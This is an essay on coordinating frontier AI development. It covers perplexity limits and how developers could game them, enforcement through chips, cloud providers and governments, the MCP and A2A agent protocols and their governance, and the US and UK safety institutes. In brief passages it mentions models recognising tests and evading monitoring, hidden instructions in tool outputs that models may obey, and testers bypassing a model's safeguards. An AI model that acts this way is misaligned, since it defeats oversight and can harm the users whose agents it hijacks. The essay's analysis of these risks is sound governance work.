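*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the most concrete recent proposal for a shared limit. It suggested on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that gave the correct next token a 25% chance every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

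*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding or monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

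Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as a yardstick on 30 November. Constantin notes that they do not say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but found three problems with perplexity as a limit. First, perplexity misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. By Faisal's account, Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

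His second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and this would cost it almost nothing, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) explains in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His third is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

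*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from ordinary research. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at a time, which would also change the measurement. The paper concludes that the limit would depend either on the companies' good faith or on auditors who could read their training code and data. The auditors might also have to train a model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

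Even honest perplexity figures need adjusting, because developers' software splits words into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a one-in-16 chance. If the word is a single token, the perplexity per token is 16. If the word is split into two tokens, each given a one-in-four chance, the perplexity per token is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to correct, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could make a shared set of texts for testing every company's models. The third party would still need access to those models.

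Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a weak standard would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve it later. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others for the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results.

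A harder problem is that keeping to the limit would become less attractive over time. While it held, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not fully use. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang, and warn that a company that broke the limit could apply it all at once and quickly get to where it would otherwise have been. A company would therefore gain more from breaking the limit the longer it had been in place, whereas a network that leaves the internet's common protocol loses more the longer everyone else has been using it.

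### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has slowed down without an agreement. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

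The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect on the danger itself. Lifland reports these medians, and the group's ranges around them are wide.

| Measure | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before a new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
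| A wait of 60–90 days | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The figures for the waiting periods assume that developers observe them for every model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests legally requiring 60 to 90 days. A wait slows development more than a pretraining delay does because it holds up the research that leads to later models. Anthropic's research continued during its six-week pretraining delay, so its next training run can use what its staff discovered in that time.

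The AI Futures Project favours a much longer slowdown, and its members think the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. But even several times that would be far less than six weeks. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei was describing harm to Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland was estimating how much extra time everyone else gets.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. That may be a bigger loss for the company than the delay. Together these steps are reasonable evidence that a leading developer will accept some loss without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that it would keep to somebody else's standard, because Anthropic decided for itself how long to wait and what to do first.

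### Who controls what developers need

In the first table, a company that skips testing gains 2 if its rival tests and 4 if its rival skips. A penalty of 3 for skipping would create a coordination problem like the one in the second table, and a penalty of 5 would make testing the better choice whatever the other company did. On the internet, the network itself imposes this penalty. A standard for frontier models would need help from someone who controls something developers cannot easily do without.

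Controlling access to chips is the most obvious way to enforce a standard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of the steps in producing advanced AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they submit to oversight. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

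Belfield's plan begins with a serial number for every advanced chip and a registry of who holds it. Auditors would then trace sales and make random checks. They could look for unreported training runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditors would learn only that the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

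The plan assumes that better models will continue to need much more compute, and Belfield says that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. He had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in mind, and Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer is evidence against the assumption. Frontier developers still need vast numbers of chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a supplier would have considerable power over them, but withholding new chips works slowly against a company that already owns several years' supply.

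Suppliers also have no commercial reason to withhold chips from developers who break a safety standard. If Nvidia refused a customer, that customer could turn to Google's or Amazon's chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of these chips, would be harder to replace, but it also profits from every order. The restrictions on sales have come from governments. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has responded partly by building up its own chip industry. ICANN avoided a similar reaction by refusing to remove Russia's domains, but anyone who used chips to enforce a safety standard would have to expect one. The literature review *International AI Institutions* treats export controls as one country's law with effects abroad, separate from the institutions that countries might build together.

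Cloud providers could act faster, because they can switch off a rented machine in minutes, but they are not independent of the developers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and all three build models of their own, so each would be judging either a company it partly owned or a competitor. If they agreed to refuse a customer, competition authorities might treat it as an illegal boycott. A law requiring providers to refuse non-compliant customers would remove both problems, but it would also make the standard compulsory.

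The third possibility is control of the market. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials should follow a defined procedure, he says, so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but still expects contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. A private body can exercise this kind of power under state authority, as FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, does when it expels a firm.

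### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already used such a power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Export law can cover software and technical information, so the government can use it against a product that customers reach over the internet. Earlier in June, an executive order had called for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Amodei had called for mandatory tests two days before the withdrawal.

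The case shows that a government can quickly cut off customers' access to a frontier model, even when the developer is among the most valuable companies in the country. Anthropic could not sell its best products for nearly three weeks, which is a much more direct penalty than losing a place on a list.

But it was a poor way to support a common standard. A penalty changes a company's behaviour in advance only if the company knows what will trigger it, as in the tables, where both companies know the penalty for skipping. The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice, with many questions still open. In June, a rival could see that the government was willing to act, but not which tests would keep its own models on sale. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut off a model they depended on, which gives them a reason to prefer one from another country. Other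 governments objected to the US role in the internet's root for a similar reason, although Washington never used that role to remove a country's domain.

### How browsers enforce certificate rules

Web browsers are a closer precedent for private enforcement than either the IETF or ICANN. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to that domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, and if a site's certificate comes from any other issuer, it shows a full-page warning that drives most visitors away.

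Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules together in an industry forum, which has no power to fine anyone. The browser makers enforce the rules by deciding which authorities their browsers trust. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome, which has about two thirds of the browser market, would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, an established American issuer. Earlier that year Entrust had issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The omission was fairly harmless, but the rules gave Entrust only days to cancel the certificates, and it delayed because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. Google cited this incident and several years of similar failures and unkept promises to improve.

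The change took effect that November. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so websites had time to find another supplier. Mozilla made a similar decision for Firefox. Early in 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. No court or regulator had ordered the browser decisions or the sale.

Google could drop Entrust because an Entrust certificate was worthless to a website if Chrome's users saw a warning. Chrome lost almost nothing, since dozens of other companies sold equivalent certificates. The evidence against Entrust was also public. Chrome accepts a certificate only if the issuer has entered it in public logs, where anyone can search for mistakes, and issuers must explain their failures on an open forum. Website owners could therefore judge whether the penalty was fair, which mattered because Google also runs a certificate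 authority and so was punishing a competitor.

### Who could play the browser's part in AI

The equivalent in AI would be a company that sits between developers and their users and can drop one supplier without losing its own customers. Apple and Google decide which apps their phone stores carry. Microsoft offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in its office software. Cloud marketplaces sell access to dozens of models. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy in large quantities. Websites and payment companies may also gain some influence as people use AI agents to shop and make bookings, because a site could refuse agents whose developer had failed an agreed test.

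Any of these could require a developer to pass such a test. A large buyer already has good reason to ask about data protection and reliability, because it bears the loss if they fail. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. When Google stops Chrome from trusting a careless certificate issuer, it protects its own users, who would be deceived by a false certificate. If Microsoft dropped a capable model because it endangered the general public, Microsoft's customers would lose a useful tool and its competitors would keep offering it.

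Replacing the supplier would also be harder. A website can change its certificate in an afternoon without visitors noticing. Only three companies lead at the frontier, and for some work their models are not interchangeable, so a distributor that dropped one would lose a large part of what it sells. It could copy Chrome's gradual approach by keeping the developer's existing models and refusing only the next one. But it would need something like the certificate logs to justify the decision, and the records of how a developer tested its model are mostly private.

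A distributor has no control over a model that the developer never sells. If the main danger comes from models that a company uses to speed up its own research, refusing to carry its products would affect only its income. A chip supplier, a cloud provider or a government could still intervene, because internal models need hardware too.

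## Has an IETF-like body formed for AI agents?

AI agents are the main exception to the argument that frontier AI needs no common protocol. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching a database or ordering supplies, with little supervision. A chatbot can answer many questions alone, but an agent is of little use unless it can work with other companies' software. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that to connect ten AI applications to 100 tools, programmers might have to write 1,000 separate connections, one for each pair. With a common protocol, they only have to implement it once for each application and each tool, or 110 times in total.

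Companies have written several such protocols. In December 2025, a group of these companies set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the closest thing AI has to an IETF, to oversee the most widely used one.

### One tool call

That protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the service in the standard format. The AI application contains an MCP client, which handles the connection to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather service as its example. If someone asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco, the exchange goes roughly like this:

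1. The client requests the server's list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. One entry, called weather_current, describes the tool in plain English and specifies its inputs: a location, which the client must supply, and units, which it may leave out.
3. The application passes the list to the model along with the user's question.
4. The model writes a request to use weather_current with the location "San Francisco" and imperial units. The application intercepts the request, and the client sends it to the server.
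5. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text, which gives 68°F and partly cloudy skies.
6. The application adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer the user.

The model never contacts the weather service directly, and the service needs no information about the model. If the application's maker replaced the model with a competitor's, the messages to the server would keep the same format. According to the documentation, MCP covers only the exchange between the application and the server, and does not specify how applications use their models.

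The application can also ask the user to approve the request before sending it. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse. They use the word "should", which by a convention borrowed from the IETF means developers may depart from the advice if they have a good reason, so a developer whose agent works unattended overnight can still comply with the protocol.

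### What Agent2Agent adds

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for work that one agent hands to another. Such work can take hours and require the receiving agent to make decisions along the way, whereas a weather lookup needs only one request and one reply. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient.

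The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what its agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. The restaurant's agent reads the card and sends a request. The supplier's agent can turn the request into a task with its own identifier, so both sides can track it across many messages. If the ingredient is out of stock, the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute and pause the task until it gets an answer. Meanwhile, the restaurant's agent uses MCP to check the restaurant's inventory. Two more protocols handle the checkout and prove that the restaurant authorised the payment.

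The restaurant never learns which model the supplier uses or what private data it consults. A2A therefore lets agents cooperate while their developers keep the models secret, much as router makers can follow RFCs without publishing their software.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its phones to installed apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. The network effect that held the internet's protocols together seems to be at work here too, despite the divide between China and the United States.

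### From Anthropic's project to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google confirmed a month later that its Gemini models would too. OpenAI had little to gain from helping Anthropic, but tool makers were already writing MCP servers, and a separate OpenAI protocol would have made them do the work twice. Anthropic and Google faced no such pressure to join Open Responses, OpenAI's proposed request format.

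*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* tracks downloads of the MCP toolkit for TypeScript, a popular programming language:

| Month | Downloads |
|---|---|
| November 2024 (launched on the 25th) | 13,822 |
| April 2025 | 4.2 million |
| November 2025 | 35.0 million |
| October 2026 | 295.6 million |

With the Python toolkit included, the total for the 30 days to mid-November 2026 was about 656 million downloads. The official registry then listed 64,935 servers. These figures exaggerate the number of people involved, because automated systems often download a fresh copy each time they build a program, and a registered server may have no users. But the growth is real, since the same measure rose more than eightfold in eleven months. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, about 15 months after launch, and note that the internet took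 around two decades to connect a similar number of computers. An MCP server is much cheaper to set up than a computer was in the 1980s, so the comparison somewhat overstates MCP's growth.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, little would change in how the project worked. The AAIF's board would decide on budgets, members and new projects, while the engineers who already ran MCP would keep full control of its technical direction. A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026. By then the AAIF had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

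### Eight companies at the top

Most of those members have little say. Bucknall and colleagues found that the foundation's charter allows at most eight platinum members. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the platinum fee as $350,000 but marks the tier as unavailable. The next tier, gold, costs $200,000 and lets members nominate someone for the one board seat that all gold members share. Of the 97 new members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February, 79 were silver members, who have no representative on the board or the technical committee.

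Other Linux Foundation funds also sell influence in tiers, but spread it more widely. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose best-known project, Kubernetes, runs programs across many machines.

| Foundation | Seats on the governing board | Seats on the main technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| AAIF | One for each platinum member; one for all gold members together | One for each platinum member |
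| PyTorch Foundation | One for each platinum member; one for every three gold members; up to three for silver members; one for associate members; one for the technical council | One for each platinum member; one for every three gold members; one for each project on the council |
| CNCF | One for each platinum member; up to three for gold members; up to three for silver members; two committee chairs; two elected programmers | The board elects six members, organisations that use the software elect two, and project maintainers elect one; the committee adds two more |

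Neither of the other two funds caps its top tier. The AAIF charter also creates a three-year "startup period", which Bucknall and colleagues did not find elsewhere. During this period, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto a change to the charter, an increase in the platinum cap or the admission of a new project. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a core value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, while the AAIF charter has no section on values and no conflict-of-interest policy.

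The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own hierarchy below the foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol. Six core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can overrule them. Under the protocol's rules, lead maintainers serve for life, and contributors have no path to the post. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other appoints the successor. At the IETF, a randomly drawn committee of participants fills the leadership posts for fixed terms, and participants can petition to remove a leader early.

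The hierarchy is partly open. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, posts belong to individuals instead of companies, as they do at the IETF, and no company has a reserved seat. The maintainers at an April 2026 event came from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). But Bucknall and colleagues found that each lead and core maintainer worked for one of the eight platinum companies. One lead maintainer also chairs the foundation's technical committee.

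Only the lead maintainers may propose a change to MCP's governance, and two thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. The vote is a weak check on the lead maintainers, because they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that any decision to share power rests with two people, which is slightly too strong because the core maintainers can still reject a change.

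Bucknall and colleagues worry that this structure allows the lead maintainers to steer the protocol towards their own employers' products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or decline to add a security measure that their employers dislike. They do not accuse anyone of abusing these powers.

### The case for concentrated control

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defend the arrangement by citing the project's rapid growth. The project's rules limit the number of core maintainers to keep a "coherent technical vision while the project scales", and a small group can make changes that a large one would debate for years.

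The July 2026 release is an example. Under the earlier design, a server had to remember each client from one message to the next, so a company with many machines had to share this information among them. The maintainers redesigned the protocol so that every request carries everything the server needs, and any machine can answer it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, this was among the changes developers had requested most. It also broke software that relied on the old method. The maintainers published updated toolkits in four languages on the same day and promised to wait at least twelve months before removing features they were retiring.

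The IETF has no comparable way to get a change adopted, because it writes specifications and leaves the software to others. IPv6 was also incompatible with its predecessor, and about half of internet users still lack it. MCP is far smaller and younger than the internet was when IPv6 appeared, so governance doesn't explain all of the difference. But controlling toolkits that developers download hundreds of millions of times a month is still an advantage.

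MCP's maintainers can find some support in the internet's history. Jon Postel managed its numbers for a quarter of a century though no one elected him, and the US Defense Department could order everyone on ARPANET to change protocols. It may also be unfair to compare a two-year-old project with the IETF, which has had four decades to develop its procedures. But Postel worked for a university under government contracts, while MCP's leaders work for companies that compete to sell AI products.

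Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might help security, since a few people could impose it from the top. Their main objection is that nothing in the rules describes the concentration as temporary, apart from the three-year startup period. People who dislike how the maintainers run MCP can copy the code and start a rival, but the companies they would need as backers already support MCP through the foundation. The freedom to start a rival also doesn't help the many people who will depend on the protocol but never contribute to it.

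The defence works better for some rules than for others. A small technical group probably moves faster. It is less clear how limiting platinum membership speeds up engineering, or why a lead maintainer must be impossible to remove. PyTorch's lead maintainer also has no fixed term, but a large majority of its core maintainers can vote to remove that person, and this has not obviously harmed the project. The Model Context Protocol roadmap has also moved the next release from December 2026 to March 2027, so central control does not guarantee speed.

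### MCP's security record

The internet's designers left security for later, and operators have spent decades trying to add it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP could go the same way. They argue only that the conditions for a similar backlog exist, and have not measured how insecure MCP is. The record so far gives some grounds for concern. MCP's official code repositories published 87 security advisories between January and mid-November 2026, 39 of them rated high or critical, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A high count partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws, which is healthy.

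Some of the trouble comes from dishonest tool makers. One unofficial server for sending email worked properly through 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. The official registry lets users report bad servers, but at launch its operators postponed features such as automatic code scanning to later versions.

Other problems come from honest developers who find security difficult. MCP's first method for registering a new client with a server was so hard to implement that researchers found a related flaw in 96.6% of the servers they tested. The maintainers introduced a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In July 2026 they marked the old method for removal in a future version. Most insecure internet protocols never got a retirement plan like this, but the old method remains in use for now.

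In April 2026 a security company reported a weakness in how applications start servers on a user's own machine. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol is designed for applications whose settings can be trusted, and the application's developer is responsible for protecting those settings. One of the proposed fixes would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its author updated it. Such a change disrupts more servers the later it is made, which is why Bucknall and colleagues want these decisions made early.

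A protocol can do little about weaknesses in the models. Text that a tool returns may contain hidden instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from the user. Developers replace their models every few months, so this risk can shrink or grow without any change to MCP.

### NIST and the IETF

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It has so far supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for public comments on agent security. Bucknall and colleagues welcome that the initiative is engaging with protocols companies have already written, since a slow official process would probably lose to the companies' protocols, much as OSI lost to TCP/IP.

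NIST can bring in expertise and outside comments that the AAIF lacks. But one declared aim of its initiative is to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which is unlikely to attract Huawei or Tencent. A Chinese government research academy and the UN's International Telecommunication Union are developing their own agent standards. If these efforts produce incompatible standards, companies that now share A2A may have to support more than one.

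The agent protocols already rely on the IETF for many of their underlying standards. MCP messages to remote servers travel over HTTP, which is an IETF standard, and A2A uses an IETF signature format to show that nobody has altered an Agent Card. MCP's July 2026 release added a check, taken from an IETF RFC, that stops a client from sending a login code to the wrong server.

Identity is the most active area of cooperation. MCP's process for first connecting an application to a private service is designed for a person at a browser who can click to approve. But an agent may be working for someone who is asleep, or it may start smaller agents that should have less authority than it does. Many developers get round this by pasting in a long-lived password, which anyone who steals it can use. The MCP roadmap includes plans for a standard way for an agent to prove who it is and on whose behalf it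 is acting. The maintainers intend to coordinate this with two IETF working groups, one on authorisation and one on how programs identify themselves to each other.

The IETF's other work on AI is more tentative. It includes the AI Preferences group's standard for web publishers and a possible new group on communication between agents. The IETF could give the new group the open procedures that the AAIF lacks. But companies have already adopted MCP and A2A, so the IETF would have to give them a reason to hand over the work or start again.

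### The bid for .agent

ICANN may also take on a role. In spring 2026 it announced its first application round for new top-level domains since 2012, and the Agent Community Foundation, which Esther Dyson advises, planned to apply for .agent. In *Know your .agent!*, Dyson (2026) compares the proposed registry to .edu, which only educational institutions can use. Anyone who registered a .agent name would have to say who was responsible for the agent. She would also like owners to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that stands to lose money has good reason to check what an agent does.

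Preparing the application alone would cost at least $500,000, and the group could not afford to win an auction. The software company Vercel and the domain seller Unstoppable Domains were also interested, so the group hoped to use a route that gives priority to bids from a recognised community. The application deadline was 12 August 2026, and Dyson expected a decision in 2027 at the earliest. In May, the group's supporters included Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud, but none of the largest AI developers.

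Its founder, Balazs Nemethi, warns that a commercial winner would control "the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". This overstates what a top-level domain can do. A2A lets a company publish an Agent Card on any domain it owns, and Jones and Blount stress that the protocol does not prescribe a single global registry. Companies can use a public catalogue, keep a private list or give partners the address. Unique names matter even less in MCP. Two servers may have the same name, and MCP's rules suggest that an application connected to both add a prefix to tell their tools apart.

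A .agent name could become a useful mark of trust if customers learned to look for it, even though owners could avoid the rules by using another domain.

### How far the AAIF meets the four conditions

The AAIF meets the first condition, a shared need, better than any other body in AI. Tool makers want to write one server that works with every application, application makers want access to every tool, and neither group can achieve this alone. The AAIF's work is also open to inspection. The specifications and code are public, maintainers must record their decisions, and an engineer who suspects a fault in MCP can build a server and test it, as she could with an Internet-Draft.

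Control is the weakest point. Eight companies, all American, run the foundation, and three of them can each block changes until the startup period ends. Alibaba, a gold member, shares one board seat with all the other gold members. Chinese companies have accepted this so far, but they might reconsider if the US government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, also intervened in the protocols.

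Anyone who left MCP for a new protocol would start without MCP's tens of thousands of existing servers. Leaving would still be easier than leaving the internet's common protocols, because a programmer can often write a bridge between two agent protocols. It will probably get harder as more companies build on MCP, which is a reason to settle soon who controls it.

The AAIF is therefore a technical steward, though a less accountable one than the IETF. But its protocols govern connections, not what a model can do or how its developer trained it. MCP would accept a correctly formatted request for the weather in San Francisco from a model that would also help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could also train a far more capable model without any change to either protocol.

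The protocols could help somebody else enforce a safety standard. A2A allows an agent to require an extension, an additional set of rules that both sides must support before they start work. A bank could in principle use an extension to demand proof that an agent's developer had passed a safety test, and refuse to deal with agents that lacked it. The AAIF could standardise the format of that proof. Someone would still have to write the test and decide who had passed, and the foundation would be badly placed to do either while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sit on its board.

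## Could AI safety institutes be the steward?

Several governments already have AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. The best known are in Britain and the United States, and both have tested frontier models before their public release.

### The British and American institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, leaving bias and free speech to others. AISI is part of the science ministry, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government set it up without legislation, so it has had to ask companies for access to their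 models, and it cannot itself fine a company or stop a release.

The United States announced its own institute in the same month and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency that also runs the agent standards initiative. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), its job was now to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), made "Super Intelligence"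 the federal government's preferred term for AI.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI therefore gets roughly $80 million, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026)). The head of NIST is now also acting director. ABC News reports that the centre suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and that Congress began asking why in August. Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October its partner Scale AI released DualChem,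 a set of questions that should help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar report from The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could be right. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but the firing and the missing reports are on the record.

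### Testing by consent

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share evaluation data. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes this as the first formal partnership of its kind. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

The institutes used this access in late 2024 to examine an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They measured how much each model could help with biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past the Anthropic model's safeguards, and usually succeeded with methods that were already public. Other developers' models had the same weakness at the time. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes published their findings, since neither institute had the authority to do more.

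Companies benefit from cooperating with safety institutes because governments already employ people who know the secrets needed to test whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. A developer cannot simply hire such people. This is the strongest reason to have a state body do some of the testing, but it applies only to a small set of dangers, and the company still decides which version of the model to hand over and how long the testers have.

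### Thirty days before release

A new arrangement began with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. As the order describes it, the process should work roughly like this:

1. Officials maintain a classified set of tests that measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.
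2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

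The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside the framework. The order never mentions CAISI. The Commerce Secretary takes part through NIST's director, who is one of several officials to be consulted, while the NSA makes the most important decision.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document, the measurements or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A month later, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) could not establish which models the framework covered, who could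 read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose early access to most of the models it was created to test.

The best-documented case happened before the framework was ready. On 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statements and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only.

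The think tank persistently criticizes the administration, and Adam Conner wrote both this article and the one about open questions, so the two are not independent. He does accept that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial, but the timing makes that motive plausible.

If the framework works as the order describes, officials could learn about a model's hacking abilities in time to warn banks and power companies. That would be valuable, but it would do little to create a common standard, because developers outside the process cannot read the tests and nobody else can check how the NSA applies them.

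### A network of ten

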